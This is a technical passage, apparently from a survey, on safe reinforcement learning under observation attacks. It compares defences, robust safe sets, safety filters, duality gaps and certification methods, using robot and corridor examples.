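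The best policy in a tempting problem uses up its whole cost allowance. Suppose the threshold is 5, a cautious policy earns 400 at a cost of 1, and a reckless one earns 600 at a cost of 21. An agent that follows the reckless policy on a random fifth of its runs earns 440 on average at a cost of exactly 5, so the cautious policy was not the best available. In general, if a policy $\pi$ costs less than $\kappa$, the agent can mix in a tempting policy $\pi'$ with probability

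$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-C(\pi)}{C(\pi')-C(\pi)}$$

and earn more without exceeding the threshold.

This result is trivial for a hard constraint, because every safe policy has a cost of zero. But reward can still push a policy toward the edge of what is allowed. If a car earns more reward by going faster, its best policy is to drive just below the speed limit, where a small error can take it over the limit.

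### Attackers who raise reward

Most research on attacks assumes that the attacker wants to lower the agent's reward. Liu and colleagues instead studied one attacker that tries to cause as many safety violations as possible and another that tries to increase the agent's reward.

An attack that raises an agent's reward can make the agent unsafe. An agent that receives false observations behaves as if it were following a different policy. If this behaviour earns more than $\pi^*$, it is tempting by definition and therefore breaks the constraint. For example, a car that underestimates its speed will speed up and arrive early. The argument holds only if the original policy is optimal, because a suboptimal agent could earn more under attack and remain safe.

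This kind of attack is also hard to notice. Operators can easily monitor progress toward a goal, but a safety signal such as a collision may come too late to serve as a warning. Liu and colleagues point out that a car that arrives late looks faulty, but few people would set an alarm for one that arrives early. This is true of many monitoring systems, though the gap is easy to fix. An alarm for unusually high reward would help, as would a separate speedometer that the attacker cannot reach.

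### Six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues tested three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast along a corridor and incurs a cost when it leaves the corridor or exceeds a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside a safe zone and incurs a cost when it leaves the zone. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested every policy for 50 episodes against each attacker. The attacker could change each number in the observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

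In Car-Run, the undefended agent earned a reward of 561 with an average cost of 0.16 without an attack. The cost-raising attacker increased its cost to 184 and its reward to 625. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car was probably speeding for most of the run. The reward-raising attacker produced almost identical figures.

Reward was a less reliable sign of an attack in some tasks than in others. Under the reward-raising attacker, the undefended agent's reward rose in all three Run tasks and in Ant-Circle. It fell by a third in Car-Circle and by more than four-fifths in Drone-Circle, which any operator would notice.

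Liu and colleagues also tried an attacker who lowers reward, the threat that the maximin objective guards against. In Car-Run, this attacker reduced the undefended agent's reward from 561 to 497 and caused no violations. In the four tasks they reported, the average cost under this attacker never exceeded 1.2. A slowed robot tends to stay within its limits. Testing only against attackers who lower reward would therefore have made these agents look safe.

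### Defences and their price

The next table compares the undefended agent with three defences. For one, Liu and colleagues took the smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed for protecting reward and added it to a safe learning algorithm. The other two train the agent while an attacker interferes with its observations. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the higher of the costs under the cost-raising and reward-raising attackers.

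| Task | Undefended | Smoothness penalty | Trained against cost-raising attacker | Trained against reward-raising attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184 | 534 / 13.8 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79 | 339 / 52 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 121 | 700 / 123 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89 | 436 / 126 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 24 | 600 / 73 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 6.8 |
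| Ant-Circle | 187 / 81 | 198 / 82 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

The smoothness penalty reduced the cost under attack a great deal in Car-Run and somewhat in Drone-Run. In the other four tasks, the cost was the same as without the penalty or higher. Training against an attacker worked much better, but the near-zero cost in Car-Run was its best result. In the other five tasks, the agents trained against the cost-raising attacker exceeded the training cost limit of 5.

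In theory, a policy that meets the cost limit against the strongest cost-raising attacker meets it against every attacker with the same perturbation budget. The attackers in the experiment relied on learned estimates of future cost and reward, so they were weaker than the strongest possible attacker. In Ant-Run, for example, the reward-raising attacker caused almost twice as much cost as the cost-raising one. The true worst-case cost may be higher than any figure in the table.

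These defences reduced ordinary reward considerably. Training against the cost-raising attacker lowered it by 10% in Car-Run, 40% in Car-Circle (from 447 to 270), and 56% in Drone-Circle.

However, Liu and colleagues did not train for the separated objective. In the notation of the earlier sections, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ R(\pi,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,\nu)\le\kappa\quad\text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal{N}$$

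and in practice $\nu$ is the attacker used in training. The agent therefore maximises its reward under attack, whereas the separated objective would maximise $R(\pi,\nu_0)$, its reward when nobody attacks. Nor is this the maximin objective, since the training attacker is not trying to lower reward. The experiment tests what a safety constraint under attack can achieve, and only indirectly what the separated objective would cost.

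The separated objective can do no worse on ordinary reward than any policy already found to be safe under attack, which limits how much reward it gives up. Using a different learning algorithm, FOCOPS, Liu and colleagues trained a Car-Circle agent that earned 306 without an attack and had an average cost below 2 under every attacker they tried. If those attackers are close to the worst case, the separated objective would lose at most 32% of the undefended agent's 447. It would still lose some reward, because the undefended policy breaks the safety constraint under attack and designers must choose the best of the remaining policies.

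### Later tests

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked a car in a driving simulator and policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Their attacker aimed to cause violations and knew much less about the agent. The simulated car's average reward stayed within 4% of normal while its cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. In Drone-Run, stronger attacks increased both the cost (from 9 to 256) and the reward (from 829 to 964), though the reward stayed below the 1,137 earned without an attack. A small physical robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 attacked runs and in none of 20 runs without an attack.

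Their results for the defences are less favourable to Liu and colleagues. At a budget of 0.10, two to four times the training budget, the agents trained against attackers did only a little better than the undefended agent in Car-Circle and worse in Drone-Run. A version of the smoothness penalty that uses the cost-raising attacker did best, with a cost of 0.8 in Car-Circle compared with 97 for the undefended agent. In Drone-Run it also lowered cost, but ordinary reward fell from 1,137 to 553.

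This is hard to reconcile with the original study, where agents trained with the same kind of smoothness penalty still had a cost of about 91 in Car-Circle at half the budget. Fan and colleagues tested one trained policy per method and used a different attack, so the ranking of the defences is still unsettled. The failure of adversarial training at larger budgets is easier to explain, since those agents were not trained to withstand such large changes.

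A simple margin of safety also helped. Some Car-Run agents trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less ordinary reward. They had no safety violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, even against an attacker with full access to their networks.

Fan and colleagues also found that total cost is a flawed measure of safety. In Drone-Circle, stronger attacks cut short up to 94% of episodes, and a crashed drone cannot commit further violations. Its total cost then falls even as its violations per step rise. This may explain why the undefended drone in the earlier table has a cost of only 24, although the attack wiped out most of its reward.

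*TCRL*, a paper from the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, tests attacks that are linked across time and aim to both lower reward and raise cost. The table compares the average cost for agents trained against the ordinary cost-raising attacker with that for agents trained using the paper's method.

| Task | Trained against cost-raising attacker: linked attack | Same agent: ordinary cost-raising attack | TCRL: linked attack | TCRL: ordinary cost-raising attack |
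|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 25.3 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 29.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the two Ball tasks, an agent trained against ordinary attacks coped with them fairly well but was far less safe once the attacker linked them across time. TCRL, which trained against linked attacks, did better against those but worse against ordinary ones in all four tasks.

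However, the linked attacker was probably not very close to the worst case. TCRL agents earned more reward under it than without any attack (18% more in Car-Run), although it was designed partly to lower their reward.

The paper also reports results with one part of TCRL removed at a time, a nearly direct test of whether defending reward protects safety. With only the defence for reward, the cost under linked attacks was 17.5 in Ball-Circle, 27.6 in Ball-Run, 4.8 in Car-Circle and 20.5 in Car-Run. With only the worst-case cost constraint, the cost never exceeded 2.7, but the agents earned 51 to 155 points less than with both parts. In these tasks, each defence mainly protected the quantity it was designed for.

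### Putting violations into the reward

Supporters of the maximin objective can again reply that designers should write better reward functions. The reward in Car-Run pays for speed and ignores the speed limit, so an attack that makes the car speed cannot reduce it. If designers subtract a penalty $p$ for each violation, the worst-case return becomes

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\ \big[R(\pi,\nu)-p\,C(\pi,\nu)\big]$$

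An attacker who causes violations now lowers the agent's reward, and the maximin objective has to defend against both.

The averages that Liu and colleagues published allow a rough test of this reply, using the lowest return that any of their attackers caused, with no penalty for violations. In Car-Run, this is 497 for the undefended agent and 464 for the agent trained against the cost-raising attacker, so the maximin objective would favor the undefended agent, which speeds under attack. It would also favor the undefended agent in Drone-Run, by 265 to 211. In the other four of the six tasks, the safer agent has the higher worst-case return, so the objective would favor it.

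A small penalty also corrects the other two cases, Car-Run and Drone-Run. At 0.9 points per violation, the undefended Car-Run agent gets $625-0.9\times184\approx459$ under the cost-raising attacker, which is less than 464. In Drone-Run, 1.7 points per violation is enough. The reply therefore holds for these figures, though choosing between two finished policies is much easier than finding the best possible policy.

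Theory also supports the reply. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a large enough penalty can replace a hard safety constraint in deterministic systems, as it also can in the finite problems discussed earlier. Their proof assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time. Larger penalties do no harm in theory, so designers do not need to know the exact minimum. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed weights in general but explicitly exempt methods that penalise only violations.

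Choosing a large enough penalty can still be difficult. A car's crash may become unavoidable many steps before it happens, and discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. If failure comes $T$ steps after it becomes unavoidable, the penalty must grow by a factor of about $1/\gamma^{T}$ to compensate. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is about 8 for 20 steps and 38,000 for 100 steps. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which the system cannot recover, if designers can identify it.

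The penalty needed for safety also depends on the rest of the reward function. In one of their examples, a satellite has to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When it earned reward only for settling into the correct orbit, any penalty above zero made the optimal policy safe. When it earned the same reward for being near the right height at any speed, including speeds that made failure unavoidable, the penalty had to be at least 111 times as large as the reward.

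Their theorem doesn't include an attacker, but a similar comparison works under attack. Suppose one policy guarantees 30 points without ever crashing, and no policy can earn more than 100. A penalty above 70 then rules out any policy that some attack is certain to crash. To rule out a policy that crashes only once in a thousand runs under the worst attack, the penalty has to exceed 70,000. A penalty large enough to rule out policies that are certain to crash can therefore still allow ones that rarely do. For a budgeted constraint, there may be no suitable penalty, as Szepesvári's example showed.

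Very large penalties also make learning harder. *Safe Value Functions* warns of poor exploration and numerical problems, and *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalties can make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues increased their attacker's budget gradually for similar reasons. However, *Safe Value Functions* also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods found useful policies that met their constraints and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm.

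In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) combined penalties with a bonus for randomness, which many standard algorithms already include. An agent at the edge of a cliff has few safe actions, so it can earn little of this bonus without risking a fall. It therefore stays back from the edge, and a larger bonus keeps it further away but lengthens its route. In their experiments, policies trained this way stayed safe under stronger random disturbances to their actions than in training.

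Those disturbances are a milder threat than false observations chosen by an attacker. Liu and colleagues tested four sizes of randomness bonus with a constrained learning algorithm and found that larger bonuses did not protect the agent. In Car-Run, the cost under the cost-raising attacker was 42 with the smallest bonus and 168 with the largest.

One advantage of the penalty is that it can still be used to choose a policy when none is completely safe. If the penalty is very large, the maximin solution is then the policy with the fewest violations under attack.

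Among safe policies, however, the penalized objective still ranks by reward under attack, as it did with Guarded and Crawl. Liu and colleagues' data include a similar case. They trained two sets of Car-Run agents with FOCOPS, one against a reward-raising attacker and one against a cost-raising attacker. Both sets averaged less than one violation per episode under every attack tested. The agents trained against the reward-raising attacker earned 487 without an attack and 435 under the attack that reduced their reward most. Those trained against the cost-raising attacker earned 473 and 461. With a moderate penalty, the maximin objective would rank the second set higher because it earns 26 points more under attack, while the separated objective would rank the first set higher because it earns 14 points more without an attack.

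## How a policy is held to a worst-case safety constraint

Liu and colleagues trained agents that seldom broke their safety limits under attack, but a new attacker might still have made them break those limits. Designers can rule out such violations if the constraint is hard, the agent observes the true state, and the designers know everything a disturbance could do at each step.

### The safe set

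Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a stairwell and the only unsafe state. At each step the robot stays put or moves one cell, and then a gust of wind may push it one cell toward the stairwell. A step in cell 1 earns 5, a step in cell 2 earns 4, a step in cell 3 earns 1, and a step in cell 4 earns nothing. The nominal model has no wind, so without a safety constraint the robot goes to cell 1 and stays there, and the first gust pushes it into the stairwell.

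To find a safe policy, designers work backwards. They start with every state outside the unsafe set $U$ and remove each one from which some disturbance can push the system out of the remaining set, whatever the agent does. Removing a state may expose its neighbours, so they repeat the step until nothing changes. If $g(s,a,w)$ is the next state after action $a$ and disturbance $w$, each pass computes

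$$K_0=\mathcal S\setminus U,\qquad K_{n+1}=\big\{s\in K_n:\ \text{for some } a,\ g(s,a,w)\in K_n\ \text{for every } w\big\}$$

If there are finitely many states, the passes end at a set $K$, which control engineers call the maximal robust invariant set. An action is safe in a state if no disturbance can move the system out of $K$ when that action is taken.

| Cell | Reward per step | Safe actions |
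|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Move right |
| 2 | 4 | Stay, move right |
| 3 | 1 | Move left, stay, move right |
| 4 | 0 | Move left, stay |

Cell 1 remains in $K$ because a robot there can move right, and the wind can then push it back only to cell 1. But the robot can't safely stay in cell 1 or enter it from cell 2, because the same gust would carry it into the stairwell. The best safe policy is to stay in cell 2 and move right whenever the wind pushes the robot out. This policy earns 4 per step in still air instead of 5.

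Removing one state can make an action in another state unsafe. If cell 1 is so icy that the robot can't leave it under its own power, the first pass removes cell 1. Cell 2 remains because the robot can still move right from there, but staying in it is no longer safe. The robot has to settle in cell 3, where it earns 1.

Once designers know the safe actions, the separated problem becomes an ordinary MDP. A policy that starts inside $K$ is safe against every disturbance if and only if it takes only safe actions in the states it can reach. After any other action, some disturbance can move the system out of $K$, and further disturbances can then force a violation. So designers delete the unsafe actions from the nominal model and run value iteration. This gives a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Xu and Mannor's example required memory because its objective combined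 returns from two models, whereas here the reward comes from the nominal model alone and the disturbances affect only which actions are available.

In this argument, the disturbance can change freely from step to step. If the wind instead either blows at every step or never blows, the robot can do better by waiting one step in cell 2. If it isn't pushed, there is no wind, and it can move to cell 1 and stay there. This policy is safe, but it needs memory, and the method above would not find it.

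### Filters, shields and two models

Control engineers have long built systems with this division between safety and performance. A safety filter sits between the agent and the motors, passing on the proposed actions that are safe and replacing those that aren't. A shield does the same thing, usually for systems with finitely many states and safety rules written in a formal logic. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, because safety depends only on the filter.

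A filter makes a policy safe, but the policy may still earn less reward than it could. Suppose the filter always substitutes the most cautious action. When an agent trained without wind tries to move from cell 2 to cell 1, the filter moves it right, to cell 3. The agent is allowed to move back, so it alternates between cells 2 and 3 and earns 2.5 per step on average. A filter that substitutes the nearest safe action would let it stay in cell 2 and earn 4 per step. In general, designers have to optimise the agent with the filter in place to solve the separated problem.

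Robust model predictive control builds the safety margin into planning. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In one common version, it minimises the cost of a plan that assumes no disturbance, but keeps the plan far enough from the unsafe states that a disturbance cannot push the system into them. A second, simpler controller corrects any drift from the plan. In the corridor, the plan would have to avoid cell 1, so the robot would again settle in cell 2.

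Aswani and colleagues made the separation explicit in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2013). Their controller uses a model learned from data to predict performance, and a simpler model with known error bounds to check that the same actions are safe. If the learned model is badly wrong, the system performs poorly but stays safe as long as the simpler model's error bounds hold. This is close to the separated objective, with the learned model serving as the nominal model.

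### Learning the safe set

Checking every state works for five cells, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* replaces the list with a learned function. Let $h(s)$ measure how far a state is from breaking a rule, with negative values for states that break it. The safety value of a state is the lowest $h$ the agent can be sure of from then on:

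$$V_h(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a\min_w V_h\big(g(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

This equation resembles Bellman's but keeps the lowest value of $h$ along the way instead of adding rewards. The states with $V_h(s)\ge0$ form the safe set. If $h$ is the cell number minus one, the safety values in cells 0 to 4 are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 2. Cell 4 has a value of 2 rather than 3 because the wind can push the robot into cell 3. Repeatedly applying this equation does not steadily shrink errors the way ordinary value iteration does, so the method adds a discount factor close to 1.

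The algorithm, called dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), trains two policies together. The safety policy maximizes the safety value, so in the corridor it would always move right. The task policy maximizes reward using only actions that the safety values allow. The paper proves that, for finite systems without randomness, the exact version converges and its safe set never shrinks as it runs. Designers could also compute the safe set first and train the task policy afterwards. That works when the values are stored in tables, but neural networks would then learn safety values from different states than those the task policy visits.

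DRAC maximises worst-case reward within the safe set. A simpler variant, SAC-RIS, removes the attacker that lowers reward, so it is the closest tested method to the separated objective. The experiments used a cart balancing a pole, a racing car that had to stay between two boundaries, and a two-legged walker. Attackers could push the cart with up to half its own force. Of the six methods, only DRAC and SAC-RIS stayed safe in every test. Two methods with ordinary safety constraints were safe only without an attacker. The other two gave the agent a reward bonus for each safe step, and both violated the safety constraints heavily even without an attacker, although one had been trained for worst-case reward.

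The attackers in these tests were the ones DRAC had trained with, so a new attacker aimed at DRAC might have done more damage. The paper reports that DRAC earned considerably more than SAC-RIS. If that holds in ordinary conditions too, the difference must come from training, since the best nominal policy on a given safe set earns at least as much there as any other safe policy. The neural networks only approximate the safety values, so the proof for the exact method does not cover the trained agents.

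### When the filter's readings are false

In all these examples, the filter receives the true state. Suppose instead that an attacker can shift the robot's position reading by one cell in either direction. The robot is in cell 1, the reading is 2, and the filter lets the robot stay because staying is safe in cell 2. The filter has worked as designed, but the next gust pushes the robot into the stairwell.

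Designers can fix this by accepting an action only if it is safe in every cell where the robot might be. A reading of 2 could mean cell 1, 2 or 3, and only moving right is safe in all three. A reading of 3 could mean cell 2, 3 or 4, where staying is safe, so the robot may stay. The robot can no longer stay in cell 2 even when nobody attacks, because it can't tell a true reading of 2 from a false one. It settles in cell 3 and gets a reward of 1 per step instead of 4. If the attacker can shift the reading by two cells, the robot has to move to cell 4, where it gets no reward.

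Sometimes no action is safe in every cell the robot could be in. Suppose cell 4 is also a stairwell and the wind can blow either way. With true readings, the robot is safe in cell 2. With a one-cell error, a reading of 2 could mean cell 1, where it has to move right, or cell 3, where it has to move left. No policy is then safe, even one that remembers every earlier reading, because the attacker can make every reading a 2.

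Memory helps in other cases, because old readings and the robot's limited speed rule out some positions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* cites work from 2023 on shields that guarantee safety when the agent observes only part of the state. A doctored camera image is much harder, because nobody can list every true state consistent with it. Engineers may do better to give the filter its own sensor that the attacker can't reach. Otherwise they have to prove that the policy acts safely on every image within the attacker's budget.

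### Budgeted constraints and the duality gap

With a budgeted constraint, designers can't simply delete actions, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost the policy runs up elsewhere. The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, with its adjustable weight $\lambda$. Here it looks for

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[R_{\text{wc}}(\pi)-\lambda\big(C_{\text{wc}}(\pi)-\kappa\big)\Big]$$

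where $C_{\text{wc}}(\pi)$ is the policy's worst-case cost and $\kappa$ is the threshold. In an ordinary constrained MDP, this gives the same value as the original problem provided that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. That property is called strong duality. It holds because reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is just another reward, collected in the same model.

In a robust constrained MDP, the two totals may come from different models. A gust that pushes the corridor robot from cell 2 to cell 1 brings it closer to the stairwell but raises its reward, so the wind that is worst for safety is not the worst for reward. The weighted sum of the two totals is then not the return of any single decision problem.

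The paper on rectified robust policy optimization proves that strong duality can fail, using an example with two states. One can read it as a machine that earns 1 for each step it runs and nothing during a service, which takes one step. A rule requires a certain discounted amount of service time. At each running step the operator requests a service with probability $q$, and a request succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A low success rate is worst for the rule and a high one is worst for reward. With $\gamma=0.5$ and a required service time of 0.1, the paper's formulas give these results:

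| Policy | Worst-case return | Guaranteed service time | Lagrangian score at $\lambda=2.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never request ($q=0$) | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Request with $q=0.42$ | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| Always request ($q=1$) | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the rule, but no $\lambda$ selects it. Below about 2.45 the score is highest for never requesting, and above it for always requesting. The gap between 1.755 and 1.727 is the duality gap. (The paper's own illustration sets the requirement at 1, which no policy can meet, so its reported gap of 21/22 is not meaningful.)

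The gap remains if we maximise nominal reward instead. If the nominal success rate is 0.5, the best policy earns 1.810 and the Lagrangian value is 1.820. A budgeted version of the separated objective also combines two models, so its best policy may again need memory.

One way to close the gap in this example is to pick a policy at random before the run begins. If the operator always requests service in 45% of runs and never requests it in the rest, the guaranteed service time averages 0.1 and the worst-case return is 1.755. Ganguly cites earlier work that relied on a similar mixture of policies. This solution is awkward for safety because more than half of the machines would never be serviced.

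*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) identifies a second problem. Gradient methods can get stuck even with the right $\lambda$. In the paper's two-model example, a change that improves the objective under one model worsens the constraint under the other, so the two gradients cancel and training stops at a poor policy.

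### Algorithms and their guarantees

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the Lagrangian. The four algorithms below all maximise worst-case reward, so none of them solves the separated problem as stated.

The epigraph method of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues begins with a target $y$ for the worst-case return and asks whether any policy reaches it while meeting the constraint. For the machine, a target of 1.7 is possible, since any $q$ between 0.42 and 0.47 works, but 1.8 is not. Repeatedly halving the range of targets leads to 1.727. To test each target, the algorithm solves

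$$\min_\pi\ \max\big\{\,y-R_{\text{wc}}(\pi),\ C_{\text{wc}}(\pi)-\kappa\,\big\}$$

Each update works only on the larger of the two shortfalls, so the gradients for reward and cost are never added together. According to the paper, this always leads to a near-optimal policy, and the number of policy evaluations needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The paper now begins with an erratum acknowledging that this guarantee is wrong. The proof replaced a set with all mixtures of its members and assumed that a certain minimum would stay the same. The erratum gives a counterexample. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the largest value of $xy$ is 1 if $y$ is −1 or 1, but 0 if $y$ is their average, so allowing mixtures lowers the minimum over $y$ from 1 to 0.

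Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, showed that the problem goes beyond one faulty step. In their example with three states and two models, always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent that starts there stays nearby. They also proved that, even for sa-rectangular sets, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets several worst-case budgets at once.

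Hard constraints avoid this difficulty because ten forbidden situations, unlike ten separate budgets, can be merged into one unsafe set, and the backward passes then work as before. With a single budget and a rectangular uncertainty set, designers can still check whether the problem has a solution. They run robust value iteration on the cost alone to find the lowest worst-case cost of any policy, then compare it with the budget.

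Ganguly's algorithm, RNPG, avoids the search over targets. It treats the objective as a cost $J_0$, which it tries to keep low, alongside constraint costs $J_n$ with thresholds $b_n$, all in the worst case:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_n\big[J_n(\pi)-b_n\big]\Big\}$$

With a large $\lambda$, the first term is small, so training reduces the worst violation until little of it remains and then improves the objective. If no total cost can exceed 10 and $\lambda=100$, the solution exceeds a threshold by at most 0.1. Designers can remove this remaining violation by tightening every threshold by a margin $\xi$, but they need to know that the optimal policy stays at least $\xi$ below every original threshold. The paper claims that training then finds a policy with no violation, within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, after a number of updates that grows as $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$.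 In four small test problems with $\gamma=0.9$, the epigraph method took about two to four times as long.

This guarantee is hard to reconcile with the 2026 hardness result, which covers the same kind of uncertainty set. Either the guarantee depends on conditions that exclude the hard cases, or its proof also has a gap. The experiments are still evidence that the method works on ordinary problems.

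Rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO) checks whether the policy violates any constraint by more than a set tolerance. If it does, RRPO works on reducing that violation; otherwise it works on increasing reward. It also keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. Its guarantee assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values and a minimum probability of visiting every state. After $T$ updates, the shortfall in reward and the possible constraint violation are each of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. More training does not reduce the second term, so the guarantee is weak for large sets. The first version of the paper left this term out, and a discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed the mistake. In a test on a small grid with traps, RRPO learned the longer, safer route, while a method that ignored uncertainty took the shortest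 one, which was risky when the floor was slippery.

RHC-UCRL is the algorithm in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*. It faces an opponent who chooses actions of its own, and it has to learn how the environment responds to both sides. It penalises only violations:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \Big[R(\pi,\nu)-\lambda\,\max\{0,\ C(\pi,\nu)-\kappa\}\Big]$$

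The Lagrangian failed on the machine partly because it gave credit for service beyond the requirement. Without that credit, any $\lambda$ above 2.73 selects the right policy, as long as each total uses its own worst success rate. But in the formula above, a single opponent has to choose between lowering reward and causing violations. For the machine with $\lambda=30$, the best policy would then guarantee a service time of about 0.095 instead of 0.1. A larger penalty shrinks the shortfall, so the paper's theorem uses a larger $\lambda$ when there are more episodes.

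Under the theorem, the average loss of worst-case reward and the average violation per episode both tend to zero as training goes on, provided that the dynamics and policies are smooth and the learned model has reliable error bars. The bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If its base were 2, an episode of 50 steps would contribute a factor of about $10^{15}$. The theorem counts violations against the opponent that the algorithm chose in each episode, which may not be the most dangerous one. In tests on balancing a pole and a pendulum, RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit, while a version without the constraint did not.

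### Robustness for the constraint, the reward or both

Mankowitz and colleagues compared these objectives directly. In addition to agents trained on the two objectives described earlier, they trained some with an ordinary constraint and others with worst-case reward but no worst-case constraint. The table shows the results for these additional agents alongside the earlier ones for RC and R3C. Excess cost is the average cost above the threshold.

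| What the method made robust | D4PG return | D4PG excess cost | DMPO return | DMPO excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the reward robust hardly reduced the excess cost, while making only the constraint robust cut it by more than a third. That supports treating safety as a separate requirement. But even the best agents exceeded the threshold by about 0.10 on average. The thresholds in the tasks the paper describes were 0.1 to 0.115, so these agents' costs were roughly twice the limit.

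The agents' training may be part of the reason. They acted only in the nominal simulator, which also supplied the next state each altered robot would have reached, so they never ran a full episode with an altered robot.

### When no policy is safe

Suppose the wind in the corridor can push the robot two cells at a time. The first backward pass removes cell 1, the second removes cell 2, and the third removes cells 3 and 4. The safe set is then empty, so the separated problem has no solution.

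One response is to limit the damage, as DRAC does by following its safety policy outside the safe set. In this corridor, a persistent wind eventually forces the robot into the stairwell from any cell, so every cell has a safety value of −1 and the undiscounted equation ranks them equally. The discounted version favours delay and sends the robot to cell 4, where the wind takes three steps to force it into the stairwell instead of one. The extra time is useful if somebody can come and help, but the robot then earns no reward, even if a two-cell gust never comes. An uncertainty set that is too large may therefore produce an agent that only defends itself.

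Designers can also shrink the set of disturbances. They look for the largest disturbance against which some policy is safe, here a one-cell gust, and state that limit. The robot then goes back to cell 2, where a single two-cell gust would push it down the stairs.

A compromise is to limit how often the worst disturbance can happen. If at most one two-cell gust can occur per trip, designers can record in the state whether it has happened yet, then repeat the backward passes. The robot now waits in cell 3, where the gust can push it only as far as cell 1. After the gust, it can safely return to cell 2. Waiting in cell 3 lowers its reward by 3 points per step until the gust comes.

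With a single budgeted constraint, designers can first find the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve, then set the threshold slightly above it and maximise reward. For the machine, the most service time that any policy can guarantee is 2/9, so a requirement of 0.2 can be met but 1 cannot. This procedure always yields a policy, but it may be far less safe than anyone wanted, in which case the designers have to decide whether to deploy the system at all.

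They can also change the machine instead of the policy. If a stronger motor lets the robot move two cells per step, it can recover from a two-cell gust. The safe set then contains cells 1 to 4 again, and the robot can settle in cell 3.

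## What can be certified under each objective

When an agent's only input is a camera image that an attacker may have altered, designers need a proof about how its neural network behaves on every image within the attacker's perturbation limit. The proof can show that the agent's actions stay the same, that its expected return stays above some bound, or that it never enters an unsafe state.

A braking car shows how these guarantees differ. The car starts 50 metres from a barrier, moves 10 metres per step until it brakes, and then needs 15 metres to stop. It earns 1 point per metre travelled, with no penalty for a crash. A network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the barrier, and the car brakes when the estimate is 27 metres or less. An attacker can shift the estimate by up to 2 metres for each brightness level in the perturbation budget. Without an attack, the car brakes 20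 metres from the barrier and stops 5 metres short of it.

| Budget in brightness levels | What an attacker can make the car do | Same actions? | Lowest return | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | Yes | 45 | Yes |
| 2 | Brake at 30 metres and stop 15 metres short | No | 35 | Yes |
| 4 | Brake at 30 metres, or brake at 10 metres and hit the barrier | No | 35 | No |

A guaranteed return of 35 points holds at budgets of both 2 and 4 levels, although the car can crash at 4. A guarantee of unchanged actions already fails at 2 levels, where the car is still safe. This guarantee is the strongest of the three and the hardest to obtain, because unchanged actions also preserve the return and safety of the ordinary run.

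### Certificates for actions

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies actions by averaging the network's value for each action over many copies of the observation, each with random Gaussian noise added. The agent takes the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, so a small attack cannot change the chosen action if its average is well above the second-highest.

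Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averages on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, with $\Phi^{-1}$ as its inverse. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the action stays the same as long as the $\ell_2$ size of the change to the observation is at most

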